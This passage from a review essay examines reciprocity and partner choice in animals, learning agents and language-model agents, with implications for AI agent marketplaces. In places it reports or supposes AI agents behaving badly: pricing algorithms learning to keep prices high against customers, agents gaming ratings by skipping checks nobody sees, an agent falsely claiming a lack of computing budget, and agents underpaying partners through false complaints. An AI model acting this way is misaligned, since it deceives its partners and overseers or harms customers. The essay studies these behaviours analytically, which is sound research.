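Beyond the first few rounds, showing models more history often reduced cooperation, which fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The effect was mildest in the prisoner's dilemma, where five of the seven models stayed at practically 100% cooperation throughout. But GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 92% with two visible rounds to 21% with 80. In the trust game, where one player hands over money in the hope of getting some back, Gemma's cooperation fell from 51% to under 10%.

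Liu and colleagues tested whether prompt length was the problem by keeping 80 rounds in view but replacing 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation in the trust game largely recovered, so the content of the record was responsible. An old defection stays visible as long as it is in the window, and the agents keep reacting to it. A long record therefore lowers the forgiveness rate q. However, the record lists an agent's own defections as well as its partner's, and replacing it removes both. Some of the recovery could therefore be due to persistence, with agents repeating their own recorded moves.

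Looking ahead helped Mistral 7B cooperate, as it had helped Qwen. Liu and colleagues trained the model further on examples of reasoning about long-run consequences, all taken from one of the four games. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. They had selected the examples for their style of reasoning, not the move chosen, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate. Nor does a score of 100% establish perfect reciprocity, because a model that cooperates regardless of past moves gets the same score when it plays a copy of itself. A defector could easily exploit such a model.

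### Agents that learn by trial and error

Language models have read a great deal about cooperation, including about tit-for-tat. Q-learning agents start from nothing. Such an agent keeps a table with an estimate of how much each move is worth in each situation, here the four outcomes of the last round. After a round that pays π, it updates the estimate for the move it made:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (π + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

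The learning rate α sets how fast the estimates change. The weight on the future, δ, plays the same role as the continuation probability w. The agent usually picks the move with the higher estimate, but sometimes picks a random one to explore.

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of these agents with people in the same repeated dilemmas. A lone defector earned 50 and its partner 12, while two defectors earned 25 each. The researchers combined three payoffs for mutual cooperation (32, 40 and 48) with four values of δ from 0.5 to 0.95, which gave 12 settings. In each setting, they trained 1,000 pairs of agents for at least 100 million rounds per pair before recording their play.

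With the standard settings for learning, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all 12 cases, and significantly more in eight. The widest gap came at δ = 0.75 with a reward of 40, where people cooperated about 60% of the time and the algorithms 0.35%. In principle, cooperation was easy to sustain there. Defecting gains 10 once and then loses 15 a round, so Grim can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 10/25 = 0.4. Evidently, two learners can fail to find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. With more exploration, the algorithms cooperated more than people, by two to four percentage points, but only at δ = 0.95 with a reward of 40 or 48.

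The algorithms that did cooperate often used different strategies from people, who mostly used tit-for-tat and Grim. The algorithms also used tit-for-tat, along with win-stay/lose-shift and a previously undocumented strategy that cooperates only if both players defected in the last round. Two agents using that strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The strategy disappeared when the algorithms trained with changing partners in larger groups, and Grim became common instead. An agent's apparent strategic character may therefore only reflect the partners it trained with.

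Still, the algorithms, like people, generally cooperated more when the rewards for cooperation were higher and when future rounds carried more weight. In an earlier version of the study, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) also had ChatGPT play. It cooperated about as often as people when these factors were at medium levels, but neither factor affected its cooperation much.

### Pricing algorithms: when reciprocity hurts outsiders

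Two shops that sell the same product face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would gain by undercutting the other, but both earn more if both keep prices high than if both cut them. A shop that cooperates by keeping its price high gives up customers it could have won and benefits its rival, while customers pay higher prices.

Kasberger and colleagues built on two studies of simulated markets, by Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Klein (2021). In these studies, Q-learning algorithms that set prices repeatedly often learned to keep them above the competitive level. After one algorithm undercut a rival, average prices dropped and then gradually rose again. One would expect this pattern from reciprocity with some forgiveness, and it arose without any agreement between the sellers.

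The drop in prices after a deviation suggests that the agents were punishing it. High prices alone wouldn't have shown this, because Q-learning agents can end up cooperating even without memory, and an agent without memory can't punish anyone. Similarly, the flycatchers' refusal to help a neighbour was more informative than their helping. The outcome also depends on the algorithm. In one pricing game that Kasberger and colleagues cite, agents that also updated their estimates for moves they hadn't made soon settled on competitive prices.

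Most of the conditions that would help the two purchasing agents reciprocate would also help two selling agents cooperate to overcharge. These include frequent dealings, reliable recognition, and a clear view of what the other side did. A marketplace that promotes these conditions to encourage reciprocity therefore risks encouraging overcharging too.

Language models might keep prices high even without the threat of punishment. Four of the five models that Pal and colleagues tested always cooperated in the first round with an unknown partner, and a seller with that habit might start with a high price and leave it there. A regulator looking for punishment would find none. But a company would presumably tell its agent to make money. When Pal and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to defecting almost always, while Llama played Grim and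 GPT-5 played a version of win-stay, lose-shift. Llama's and GPT-5's strategies could keep prices high, while near-constant defection would start a price war. Results from abstract games can't settle which strategy would prevail in a market.

### Cooperating because the game is repeated

An agent may cooperate in a repeated game because it expects repayment, or because it would cooperate anyway. To tell which, an experimenter has to weaken or remove the repetition and see whether the agent still cooperates. The six models in CoopEval defected when they played only once, so repetition clearly affected their choices. Other tests have given less clear results.

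Pal and colleagues made further rounds less likely by lowering the continuation probability (w) from 0.99 to 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro then opened with cooperation less often, and GPT-5 forgave less. Claude played Forgiver and Llama played Grim at every value tested. Llama's consistency is weak evidence that it ignores w, because Grim still works at w = 0.5 with these payoffs. Claude's consistency is stronger evidence, because Forgiver loses to permanent defection at all of these values, and by more as w falls.

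A known last round is a cleaner test, because players can't repay anything that happens in it. When Pal and colleagues told five models that a game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the tenth and the other four cooperated to the end. Affonso found both patterns among newer models. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of opening rounds, in more than half of the games through round nine, and in none in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, compared with 10–20% for people. Some of its opponents had been defecting all along, so its rate with cooperative partners was probably higher. A Claude that still sends a careful report in the last exchange is better for its partner, but its own principal pays for that report and gets nothing back.

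*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compares 100 rounds against a fixed partner with 100 rounds against shuffled partners. In the human data it uses, cooperation fell from 56.1% with a fixed partner to 28.5% with shuffled ones. Of the five models tested, Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions, Falcon 7B stayed above 87% in both, and Gemma 7B fell from 93% to 88%. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini MoE cooperated more with shuffled partners, with Phi rising from 28% to 50%.

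Besides changing the partner, the shuffled condition removed the agent's record of earlier play with the opponent and gave the opponent no memory. Both changes should have made cooperation even less worthwhile, yet it did not drop, which is harder to explain as reciprocity. These models were small, and some were old. A larger model might well respond as people do.

More capable models can also keep cooperating when no repayment is possible. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models as Han and colleagues, except that GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-5.4 Nano, in a six-player game. Over ten rounds, each player could pay into a shared pool. If the pool fell short of its target, everyone risked losing what they had kept. Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four also paid when the risk was zero and paying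 could only lose them money.

Scripted partners had little effect on how much the models contributed. When the other five players contributed nothing, the target was out of reach and any contribution was wasted, but none of the models stopped contributing altogether. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy would earn more at a given risk, yet they kept contributing about the same amount in the game. If Huynh and colleagues had only let each model play with copies of itself, they would have seen steady cooperation but not how little it depended on the other players.

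## How partner choice works, in animals and in learning agents

Huynh and colleagues found that some language models kept contributing to a shared pool even when the other players gave nothing. Such an agent can't deter cheats by withholding help, but it may still do well if it can choose whom to help. Campennì and Schino (2014), in *Partner choice promotes cooperation*, tested this with simulated agents that always cooperated, each helping the partners that had helped it most. Over many generations of selection, these agents outperformed agents that never helped.

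Whether such agents succeed depends on how they choose partners. Agents that help whoever is nearest lose to selfish ones. Campennì and Schino (2016), in *Symmetry-based reciprocity*, found that agents that help whoever is most like them in an arbitrary trait also lose, even when the recipient gains 50 times what the helper gives up. A selfish agent is as likely as a generous one to be nearby or to share a trait, so neither rule protects the helper from selfish partners. A purchasing agent that favoured partners running the same model would be just as exposed, unless a partner's model was a good predictor of its behaviour.

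An agent needs only its own experience to leave a bad partner. After a sloppy report, the purchasing agent stops dealing with that partner and takes the next one available, about which it knows nothing. To select a partner on its record, the agent compares how candidates treated others before it deals with any of them. Somebody therefore has to observe those dealings and pass on the results, and each candidate has to keep the same name so that its record can be matched to it. In indirect reciprocity, an agent uses the same kind of record to decide whether to help its current partner. An agent with several partners can also compare them without any shared record, as the agents in the 2014 simulations did.

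### Biological markets

In 1994 Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein proposed treating partner choice as a market. In a biological market, animals trade services such as grooming or cleaning, and at least some of them can choose among several trading partners, so what each side gets depends on supply and demand. Suppose one retailer's agent is the only one able to vet suppliers in Vietnam, while thirty can vet suppliers in Germany. The thirty compete to trade with the Vietnam agent, so it can ask for two reports in return for each of its own. Biologists call this outbidding competition, and Schino and Aureli describe it as replacing the punishment that fixed partners rely on. They cite a study of wild vervet monkeys in which supply and demand determined the market value of animals that provided food.

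Having alternatives also changes how animals treat the partner they have. Schino and Aureli cite a study of cleaner fish and one client species, a surgeonfish, which made less effort to control the cleaner when it had more opportunity to choose. They also describe a food-sharing experiment that tested tufted capuchin monkeys in pairs and in threes. In threes, partner choice had a stronger effect on sharing than rewarding and punishing did (effect sizes of 0.289 and 0.194). Rewarding and punishing also seemed to matter less in threes than in pairs. Because the experimenters set the group size, this is better evidence than the surgeonfish study that alternatives reduce the use of punishment.

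The same seems to hold for people. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* reports that people adjust both motivations to how easily they think others can switch partners. Most of the language-model experiments described so far gave each agent a single partner it couldn't leave, so they may overstate how much the same models would retaliate if they could switch partners.

Schino and Aureli concluded by elimination that partner choice prevails. In chimpanzees, for example, researchers found no short-term link between grooming and food sharing, yet the food a chimpanzee had received from a partner best predicted how much it gave that partner in the long run. Schino and Aureli attribute such long-run patterns almost entirely to partner choice, arguing that a favour's effect on the chance of an immediate return fades steadily and must be negligible after the measured period.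 That is doubtful for animals that rarely get a chance to repay, such as superb starlings.

Their explanation of why group-living animals would choose partners is more convincing. A monkey that lives with the same companions every day loses almost nothing by trying out partners and switching between them. It doesn't have to remember each favour if every favour makes it a little more attached to the giver. Schino and Aureli call this emotional bookkeeping. The attachment is a running total that can combine grooming, food and support in fights. A software agent could get the same effect by keeping one score per partner.

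Plants and fungi can choose partners without being able to move. Mycorrhizal fungi live in and around plant roots, and *Mechanisms of cooperation in the plants-arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi-bacteria continuum* describes carbon flowing down from the plant while nutrients flow up. One plant usually connects to several fungi, and one fungus to several plants. Toby Kiers and colleagues showed in 2011 that roots sent more carbon to the fungi that supplied more phosphorus, and that fungi sent more phosphorus to the roots that supplied more carbon. Each side can therefore trade less with a poor partner without ending the relationship. Denison and Muller state in *Maintaining Cooperation* that, in any such arrangement, individuals that fail to cooperate must on average leave fewer descendants than those that cooperate. A purchasing agent with ten partners could similarly move some of its requests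 from the worst partner to the best.

### What leaving can do on its own

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016) analysed the simplest version of partner choice in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*. Some players always cooperate and others always defect, but all of them leave any partner that defects. Players without a partner then pair up at random, knowing nothing about each other. Some cooperating pairs also separate by chance, as when a contract ends.

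Suppose that cooperating pairs in the standard example last 10 rounds on average, and let q be the share of cooperators among the players looking for a partner.

1. A cooperator finds another cooperator with probability q, and the two then earn 2 each for an average of 10 rounds. Otherwise it meets a defector, earns 0 and leaves after one round. The average match lasts 10q + (1 − q) = 1 + 9q rounds, so a cooperator earns 20q/(1 + 9q) per round.
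2. A defector's matches all last one round. It earns 3 from a cooperator and 1 from another defector, which averages 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q.
3. Cooperators do better if 20q > (1 + 2q)(1 + 9q). This simplifies to (6q − 1)(3q − 1) < 0, which holds only for q between 1/6 and 1/3.

When q is below 1/6, cooperators lose too many rounds to defectors before they find each other. When it is above 1/3, defectors find new cooperators to exploit so easily that losing a partner hardly hurts them. If q starts between 1/6 and 1/3, it rises to 1/3, where both types earn 1.67 per round. This mix is stable because a rise in q favours defectors and a small fall favours cooperators.

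At that point, two-thirds of all players cooperate, but defectors outnumber cooperators two to one among those looking for a partner. A cooperator's match lasts four rounds on average and a defector's only one, so most cooperators are already paired at any given time.

Longer partnerships help a great deal:

| Average length of a cooperating pair | Share of cooperators needed at the start | Share in the stable mix | Share among those looking for a partner | Average payoff per round |
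| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 rounds | 33% | 67% | 33% | 1.67 |
| 20 rounds | 12% | 88% | 44% | 1.88 |
| 100 rounds | 2% | 98% | 49% | 1.98 |

If cooperating pairs last fewer than nine rounds on average, defectors take over from any starting point. Zhang and colleagues' general condition is that the chance of a cooperating pair breaking up after a round must be below (b − c)²/(b + c)², which is 1/9 here. With the same payoffs, direct reciprocity between fixed partners needs an average of only two exchanges. Leaving is the weaker deterrent because a defector whose partner leaves gets a new one in the next round, whereas a defector facing Grim gets nothing more from its partner.

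The fourth column matters to honest newcomers because even in a population where 98% cooperate, about half of the players looking for a partner are defectors. A newcomer that cooperates would meet about one defector on average before its first cooperator, or two if pairs last only 10 rounds.

Mistakes are a bigger problem, because a player that leaves after any defection also leaves after an accidental one. If one intended act of cooperation in a hundred goes wrong, a cooperating pair that would have lasted 10 rounds lasts about 8.5, and there is no longer any value of q at which cooperators do better. Giving each partner a second chance would keep more cooperating pairs together, but it would also give each defector a second round with its victim.

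#### Making it expensive to start again

This model's main weakness is that a defector can return to the market without penalty. Suppose each search for a partner reduces a player's payoff by s. In a population of cooperators, a player searches once every 10 rounds and earns 2 − s/10 per round. A lone defector has to search every round, so it earns 3 − s. Full cooperation is stable if 2 − s/10 > 3 − s, or s > 10/9.

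Lost time has the same effect. If a player without a partner earns only the 1 it starts with, full cooperation is stable as long as finding a partner takes more than 1.25 rounds. The time lost in searching keeps black hamlets from deserting each other. An AI agent that can find another partner in a second has no such restraint unless the marketplace adds one, such as a joining fee. But honest newcomers and agents whose partners have shut down would also have to pay the fee.

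Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 264 students, with payoffs b = 3 and c = 1. Pairs continued with probability 5/6 unless somebody left. The students cooperated 72% of the time with fixed partners, 56% when they could leave and 32% when the researchers reshuffled them every round. The model had predicted 82% for the students who could leave, but they often stayed with defectors. Students chose to continue 53% of the time after a partner defected and 92% of the time after a partner cooperated.

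Students cooperated less when they could leave their partners than when their partners were fixed. The evidence for this comparison is limited, because only one of the five groups had fixed partners.

### Cautious beginnings

A slow start can also deter cheats. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) explains that when players can leave without penalty, no population in which everyone cooperates from the first round can be stable, because a player could defect and leave, earning the highest possible payoff every time. Players can prevent this by defecting in the opening rounds of each partnership, which economists call a trust-building phase, and then cooperating only with partners that stay.

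How long the phase has to be depends on the payoffs. In the standard example, where pairs last 10 rounds on average, one opening round isn't enough. Players who complete it and then cooperate earn (1 + 9 × 2)/10 = 1.90 per round. A cheat who completes it, defects in the second round and leaves earns 1, then 3 in the nine cases out of ten where the pair survives. The cheat therefore earns an average of 3.7 over 1.9 rounds, or 1.95 per round, which is more than the cooperators earn. With two opening rounds, the cheat earns only 1.60 per round. The extra wait lowers the cooperators' payoff to 1.81, but that is still more than the 1.67 in the mixed population above.

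Any opening stage that takes time and yields little, hostile or not, can deter cheats, because they have to repeat it with every new victim. Vampire bats groom strangers before sharing food with them, and two purchasing agents could begin by exchanging reports on minor suppliers. The method doesn't rely on shared information about who has cheated, so a cheat can't evade it by changing its name.

Graser and colleagues also simulated evolution with and without the option to leave, in populations of 100. They varied b from 1 to 6 times c, and the chance that a pair survives each round from 0.01 to 0.95. The cooperation rate was at least as high with the option to leave as without it at every combination of these values, and 42% higher on average. They stress that the 42% figure depends on the range of values they chose.

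One reason for the increase is that cooperators stay together, so defectors mostly meet other defectors. This matters only when defectors are fairly common. A rare defector does better against players who leave than against players who stay and punish, because a partner who leaves frees it to exploit someone else.

The option to leave also helps populations escape from universal defection. When everyone defects, a strategy that defects and then leaves earns as much as one that defects and stays, so it can spread by chance. Once leaving is common, staying distinguishes a player from the majority. A new strategy that defects once, stays, and then cooperates with any partner who also stays can then earn more than the others.

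These simulations seem to conflict with the students' results, probably because Graser and colleagues averaged over very long histories in which cooperation collapses and recovers many times. Faster recovery raises that average, but a session of 60 rounds is too short to show the effect. The simulations also assumed that players never make mistakes, which favours any strategy that leaves after a single defection.

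### What selfish learners discover

Learning, like evolution, can produce these strategies. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), trained agents purely to maximise their own rewards and let them choose partners. The agents learned to retaliate against defectors and to cooperate with others. The setup made this much easier, though, because each agent could see every candidate's last move and pick any candidate without its consent.

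*Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Leung and Turrini, 2024) studied 20 agents that could leave a partner but not choose the next one, which was assigned at random. Earlier researchers had produced cooperation in this setting by forcing agents to leave defectors and stay with cooperators, a rule known as out-for-tat. Leung and Turrini's Q-learning agents learned this rule without being forced to follow it, along with tit-for-tat, and cooperation prevailed. When the agents were instead matched at random every round, defection took over. But agents could still see the last move a new partner had made against someone else, so they had a little information about its past behavior.

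Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, removed that record as well. Agents could learn one policy for strangers and another for partners they had already met. Within 100 training episodes of 20 rounds each, most of them had learned to defect against strangers and then to stay with a partner that had defected too. Much later, they learned to cooperate from the second round on and to leave partners that kept defecting. Mutual cooperation stabilised at about 75%. Without being programmed to, the agents had developed a trust-building phase much like the one Graser and colleagues derived.

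When agents could learn a separate policy for the second round too, most of them defected in both opening rounds, and mutual cooperation reached only about 60%. They also learned extremely slowly, taking around 100,000 episodes to settle on leaving defectors and millions to reach stable cooperation. No principal would accept that many failed exchanges, so deployed agents would have to learn such policies in simulation or start with them.

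#### Why a population has to vary

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) explains mathematically when this kind of learning works. Policy gradient is a training method that makes actions more probable if they have brought high rewards. Each agent in the model has a single probability of cooperating, which it applies to every partner. Cooperating always lowers an agent's payoff in that round by c, so the agent can benefit only if cooperating leads to a better partner in the next round.

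Suppose half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10%, so that a random partner cooperates 50% of the time. Under out-for-tat, an agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too, which happens half the time. A partner that has just cooperated will do so again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Otherwise, the agent draws a new partner, which cooperates with probability 0.5. Its next partner therefore cooperates with probability 0.66 on average. If the agent had defected, that probability would have been 0.5. The difference, 0.16, equals the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population.

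This is true in general, so cooperating now is worth b times the variance in the next round. In a two-round episode, the agent also has to recover the cost of cooperating in the last round, which brings nothing back. Cooperation therefore increases if b × variance > 2c. A probability's variance is at most 1/4, so help has to be worth more than eight times its cost (b > 8c). Russell and colleagues state a looser bound, b > 4c. The standard example falls far short of b > 8c, though longer episodes relax the requirement.

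If all agents cooperate with the same probability, switching partners makes no difference. Agents that start out identical can still diverge through random variation in what they learn, and in the simulations a higher learning rate makes this happen faster. In the long run, the population tends to divide into a cooperating cluster and a defecting one. If the agents in a marketplace all run the same model with the same instructions, they may be too similar for partner choice to matter much.

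Russell and colleagues also prove that always switching partners and always staying with the same one both end in defection. The result about staying is consistent with the theory of direct reciprocity, because each agent in the model has a single probability of cooperating, whatever its partner does, and so can't play tit-for-tat. More surprisingly, keeping *defecting* pairs together and splitting all others also promotes cooperation. Under that rule, an agent that defects risks staying with another defector.

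### Choosing on a record

Records of past behavior make partner choice much more effective. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (2015) describes simulations in which each player has an image score, a public tally of how often it has helped. Players cooperated 52% of the time when the program assigned partners at random, and 96% of the time when they could choose partners by their scores.

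Agents may need only a very incomplete record of each other's past behaviour to cooperate. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026), 30 learning agents chose partners each round. When they had only their own experience to go on, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. This rose to just over 40% when both members of a pair, not just the one that chose, learned from the encounter about whom to choose. It rose above 90% when one randomly selected agent watched each game and remembered what the two players did. With 50 agents and one observer per game it was about 85%, and a second observer brought it back above 90%.

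Agents relying on their own experience did much better in *Defection at First Sight*, where they reached 75% cooperation. The most important difference between the two studies is probably who could refuse to play. In the observer study, a chosen agent had to play, so a defector could keep returning to the same trusting partner. Without observers, the agents that always cooperated attracted the most partners, while most of the population learned to defect. In *Defection at First Sight*, either side could walk away. A marketplace that lets agents choose partners but not refuse them may therefore expose its most cooperative members to exploitation.

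#### Competing to look generous

Agents that are chosen on their records have a reason to improve them. This is useful as long as giving more help is the only way to do that. But a record contains only what somebody observed. If a marketplace rates purchasing agents on how fast their reports arrive and how thorough they look, an agent can gain by putting its effort into those features and skipping the checks nobody sees.

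*Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (2025) reports a related drawback. An agent with a stake in its partner's welfare, as in pseudoreciprocity, has a reason to help even if the partner never finds out. Partner choice increased the help that others could see but reduced this unseen help, plausibly because a partner who is easy to replace or may soon leave is less worth looking after. For AI agents, this would mean that a market where partners change very easily improves visible service but reduces the care that ratings don't capture.

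### When there is nobody better

Partner choice also fails if agents have no good alternative. In the stable mix of the worked example, a cooperator that looks for partners earns an average of 1.67 per round. With a partner that cooperates a fraction p of the time, it earns 2p. If it can only stay or leave, it does better to stay whenever p exceeds 0.83, so the partner can shirk in about one round in six without losing the cooperator. If looking for partners earns only 1.2 per round, the partner can shirk in 40% of rounds.

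Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021), in *Nothing better to do?*, use the same idea to explain why biologists haven't found partner choice in many places where they would expect it, such as collective hunting. To reject a poor hunting companion, an animal needs both a better companion and prey for them to hunt together. When resources are scarce, both are rarely available at the same time, and an animal that waits gets nothing in the meantime. In their simulations, partner choice led to cooperation only in rich environments or among individuals that were efficient at exploiting their environment. Partner choice is easier in cleaning and pollination because the partner is itself the resource.

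AI agents will often have many potential partners, but not for every task. A retailer may have spent several months connecting its systems to one partner's, or only one agent may have access to a country's company register. Agents in these cases can still have a basis for cooperation, because partners that can't easily replace each other are likely to meet again, which raises w. Punishment can also remain possible. A client fish with only one cleaning station within reach can still chase a cleaner that cheats.

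### Language models in a labour market

Unlike the learners above, language-model agents start with knowledge of contracts, prices and reputations. In *DIAGON*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market in which 25 such agents hire each other. Five agents run on each of five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. Agents on the same model have different skills, such as coding or data analysis.

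In each round, every agent receives tasks it isn't allowed to do itself and posts them for other agents, who submit sealed bids with a price and a proposal. The poster compares the bids and the bidders' payment records, then accepts one bid or rejects them all. The winner does the work at its own expense. After inspecting the result, the poster pays anything from half the agreed price to the full amount.

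A poster can cheat on the final payment by falsely complaining about good work, which saves it up to 5 if the price is 10. The contractor can't recover the money, but agents see a poster's record before they bid on its tasks, so they can stay away or ask for more next time. Both sides therefore have some choice of partner and can use records. Diagon also puts the agents under selection by removing the poorest agent and copying the richest every six rounds.

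The agents completed useful work at a profit, but partner choice and records together did not eliminate friction over payment or the temptation to underpay. Some agents specialised in posting tasks and others in doing them, and some pairs formed in which each agent hired the other. These pairs resemble the reciprocal relationships of primates and are hard to interpret for the same reason. Two agents may hire each other because each has paid the other fairly, or because they keep needing each other's skills, as a coder and a data analyst might.

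Liu and colleagues also found that changing a single market rule could have unintended effects on who traded with whom, how agents behaved and how much they earned. A rule that works in a two-player game may therefore work differently in a market where agents can respond by changing partners or prices. Diagon lets researchers hide payment records or assign partners directly while keeping the tasks and models the same. If agents kept hiring each other with the records hidden, complementary skills would be the better explanation.

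## Cooperation without repayment: shared interests and trained dispositions

Reciprocity and partner choice both work by making agents worse off if they shirk. Some agents help without this threat, because helping benefits them anyway or because training has made them helpful. Biologists have worked out in detail how helping can benefit the helper without repayment. Clutton-Brock attributed most cooperation between unrelated animals to such benefits and to manipulation. Researchers have only recently begun to test how much of language models' helpfulness can be explained by benefits to the helper.

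### How helping can pay for itself

In by-product mutualism, an animal acts for its own sake and others happen to benefit. *Why mutual helping in most natural systems is neither conflict-free...* (Bshary, Zuberbühler and van Schaik) gives the example of seals that swim closer together when they cross waters with great white sharks. A seal that moves closer to its neighbour lowers the risk for both of them. It could withhold this benefit only by putting itself in danger.

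The two purchasing agents are in the same position once the private gain g from a careful report exceeds its cost. With g = 1.5, an agent that writes a careful report earns 3.5 if its partner cooperates and 1.5 if its partner defects, compared with 3 and 1 for a sloppy report. In an experiment that Leimar and McNamara describe, pairs of blue jays learned to cooperate when cooperating earned more whatever the partner did, but not when their rewards formed a prisoner's dilemma.

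In pseudoreciprocity, the helper gives something up now to make a by-product benefit more likely later. Richard Connor described it in 1986, and *The Benefits of Mutualism* (Connor, 1995) gives the example of hornbills that forage with dwarf mongooses. The mongooses disturb insects and other prey, which the hornbills catch. The hornbills warn of birds of prey that hunt mongooses, even those that are no danger to hornbills, and ignore those that hunt neither species. The warnings help keep the mongooses alive, and the mongooses go on stirring up prey because they are looking for food themselves.

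Suppose the hornbill loses 1 unit by giving a warning and has a probability p of gaining extra food worth r as a result. Warning benefits the hornbill on average if pr exceeds 1. The mongoose does not have to repay anything, and it could withhold the benefit only by going hungry. Connor concludes that neither side can cheat in such an arrangement, but he notes that a recipient may misrepresent how much help it needs. An AI agent could do this by claiming to lack the computing budget for a job it would have done anyway.

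Group augmentation applies where animals do better in larger groups. *Group augmentation and the evolution of cooperation* (Kingma, Santema and colleagues, 2014) describes the idea that helpers which raise a group's reproductive success benefit from living in the larger group that results. When Kokko, Johnstone and Clutton-Brock modelled such helping in *The evolution of cooperative breeding through group augmentation* (2001), biologists disagreed about whether it could be stable. Wild dogs are a plausible case. *Do social groups prevent Allee effect related extinctions?* explains that they breed cooperatively and survive only in groups, so each dog's prospects depend on the size of its pack. But pack members are often related, so kin selection could account for some of the help.

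Suppose a dog loses 1 unit by helping to raise a pup, and each extra pack member is later worth v units to every dog in the pack. The helper gains overall if v exceeds 1, even if the other dogs do nothing. If v is only 0.5 in a pack of ten, the pup is worth 5 units to the pack, but the dilemma remains because the helper gets back only 0.5 of the 1 unit it lost.

In the model in *Fitness drivers of division of labor in vertebrates*, a helper that benefits from a larger group also gains more by doing whichever job the others neglect. Offspring can die of either predation or starvation, so breeders are most productive when the group puts similar effort into defence and into work such as feeding. Purchasing agents could have a similar reason to help a third retailer's agent get started, if that agent would later vet suppliers in a country that none of them covers.

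### A stake in the partner's success

In all these cases, the helper gains something when its partner does well. Gilbert Roberts proposed in 2005 that biologists measure this by a stake, s, the fraction of a partner's gain or loss that the helper shares. If the helper loses c by helping and the partner gains b, the helper's share of that gain is sb, so helping leaves it better off overall if sb > c. Hamilton's rule for relatives has the same form, with r, the degree of relatedness, in place of s.

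The table adds s times the partner's payoff to the agent's own payoff in the standard example:

| | No stake | s = 1/2 | s = 3/4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Only the partner defects | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Only the agent defects | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

Cooperating instead of defecting changes the agent's total by 2s − 1, whatever the partner does. At s = 1/2, the agent is indifferent, a case that Bshary and colleagues also work out. At s = 3/4, it earns 0.5 more by cooperating, so there is no longer a dilemma.

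The result is less simple if the gain from defecting depends on the partner's move. With Axelrod and Hamilton's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with a stake of 1/2 in its partner does best to defect against a cooperator (5 instead of 4.5) but to cooperate with a defector (2.5 instead of 1.5). Game theorists call this a snowdrift game, after two drivers stuck behind the same drift. Each would rather let the other dig, but would dig alone if the other refused. Two agents with this stake in each other could therefore end up with one cooperating while the other defects.

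Unlike relatedness, a stake can also disappear. Bshary and colleagues describe a species of slave-making ant in which several unrelated queens start a nest together. The queens must quickly produce enough workers to defend the nest, and if one fails to contribute, they all fail. Once there are enough workers, the queens no longer need each other and fight until only one survives.

A stake that is too small to make help worthwhile by itself can still make reciprocity easier. Suppose two agents in the donation game play Grim and each has a stake s in the other. They earn (b − c)(1 + s) per round by cooperating, and a defector earns b − sc once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is stable if

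w ≥ (c − sb)/(b − sc).

In the standard example, a stake of 1/4 lowers the required continuation probability from 0.50 to 0.29. This supports Earl and colleagues' view that animals can gain more by helping conditionally even when they already receive by-product benefits. Likewise, the blog post *New paper* (2023) calls the choice between reciprocity and pseudoreciprocity a false dichotomy, because the difference is a matter of degree.

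### Which AI agents have a stake in each other

Interests are most clearly shared when the agents have a common principal. If one retailer owns both purchasing agents, s = 1 and any help with b > c is worth giving. If one retailer owns 30% of the other, its stake is about 0.3, and help is worth giving only when the benefit is more than about 3.3 times the cost. The stake belongs to the owner, though, and the agents act on it only if their instructions reflect it. If two departments of one company judge their agents by separate budgets, they can recreate the dilemma despite having the same owner.

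A common task gives agents a stake in each other for as long as it lasts. The size of the stake depends on how they share the proceeds. Suppose a client pays a team for a finished product, and the members split the fee equally but each pay for their own computing. If careful work costs an agent 1 and raises the fee by 2, an agent in a team of two gets back 1 and only breaks even. In a team of ten, it gets back 0.2 and does better by shirking. The ant queens avoid this problem because one failure ruins the nest for all of them. Agents on a large project would have the same incentive only if the client paid nothing for a product with a single faulty part.

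Sharing weights does not by itself give two copies of a model a shared interest, since they may work for rival retailers. Kin selection has led relatives to help each other in nature, but a language model has not been selected in this way unless its training rewarded copies for each other's success. Copies may find it easier to predict each other, and they may have similar goals if nobody has given them different ones. But models with different weights can also have similar goals, so an experimenter has to vary weights and goals separately.

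### Telling shared interest from a disposition to help

An agent may also help because of a disposition it acquired in training, without any gain to itself or its principal. While the partners' interests coincide, it behaves the same way as an agent that helps out of shared interest. According to *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026), an agent that helps a copy because they have the same goals should stop once the copy's goals conflict with its own, while an agent that values the copy's success for its own sake should continue.

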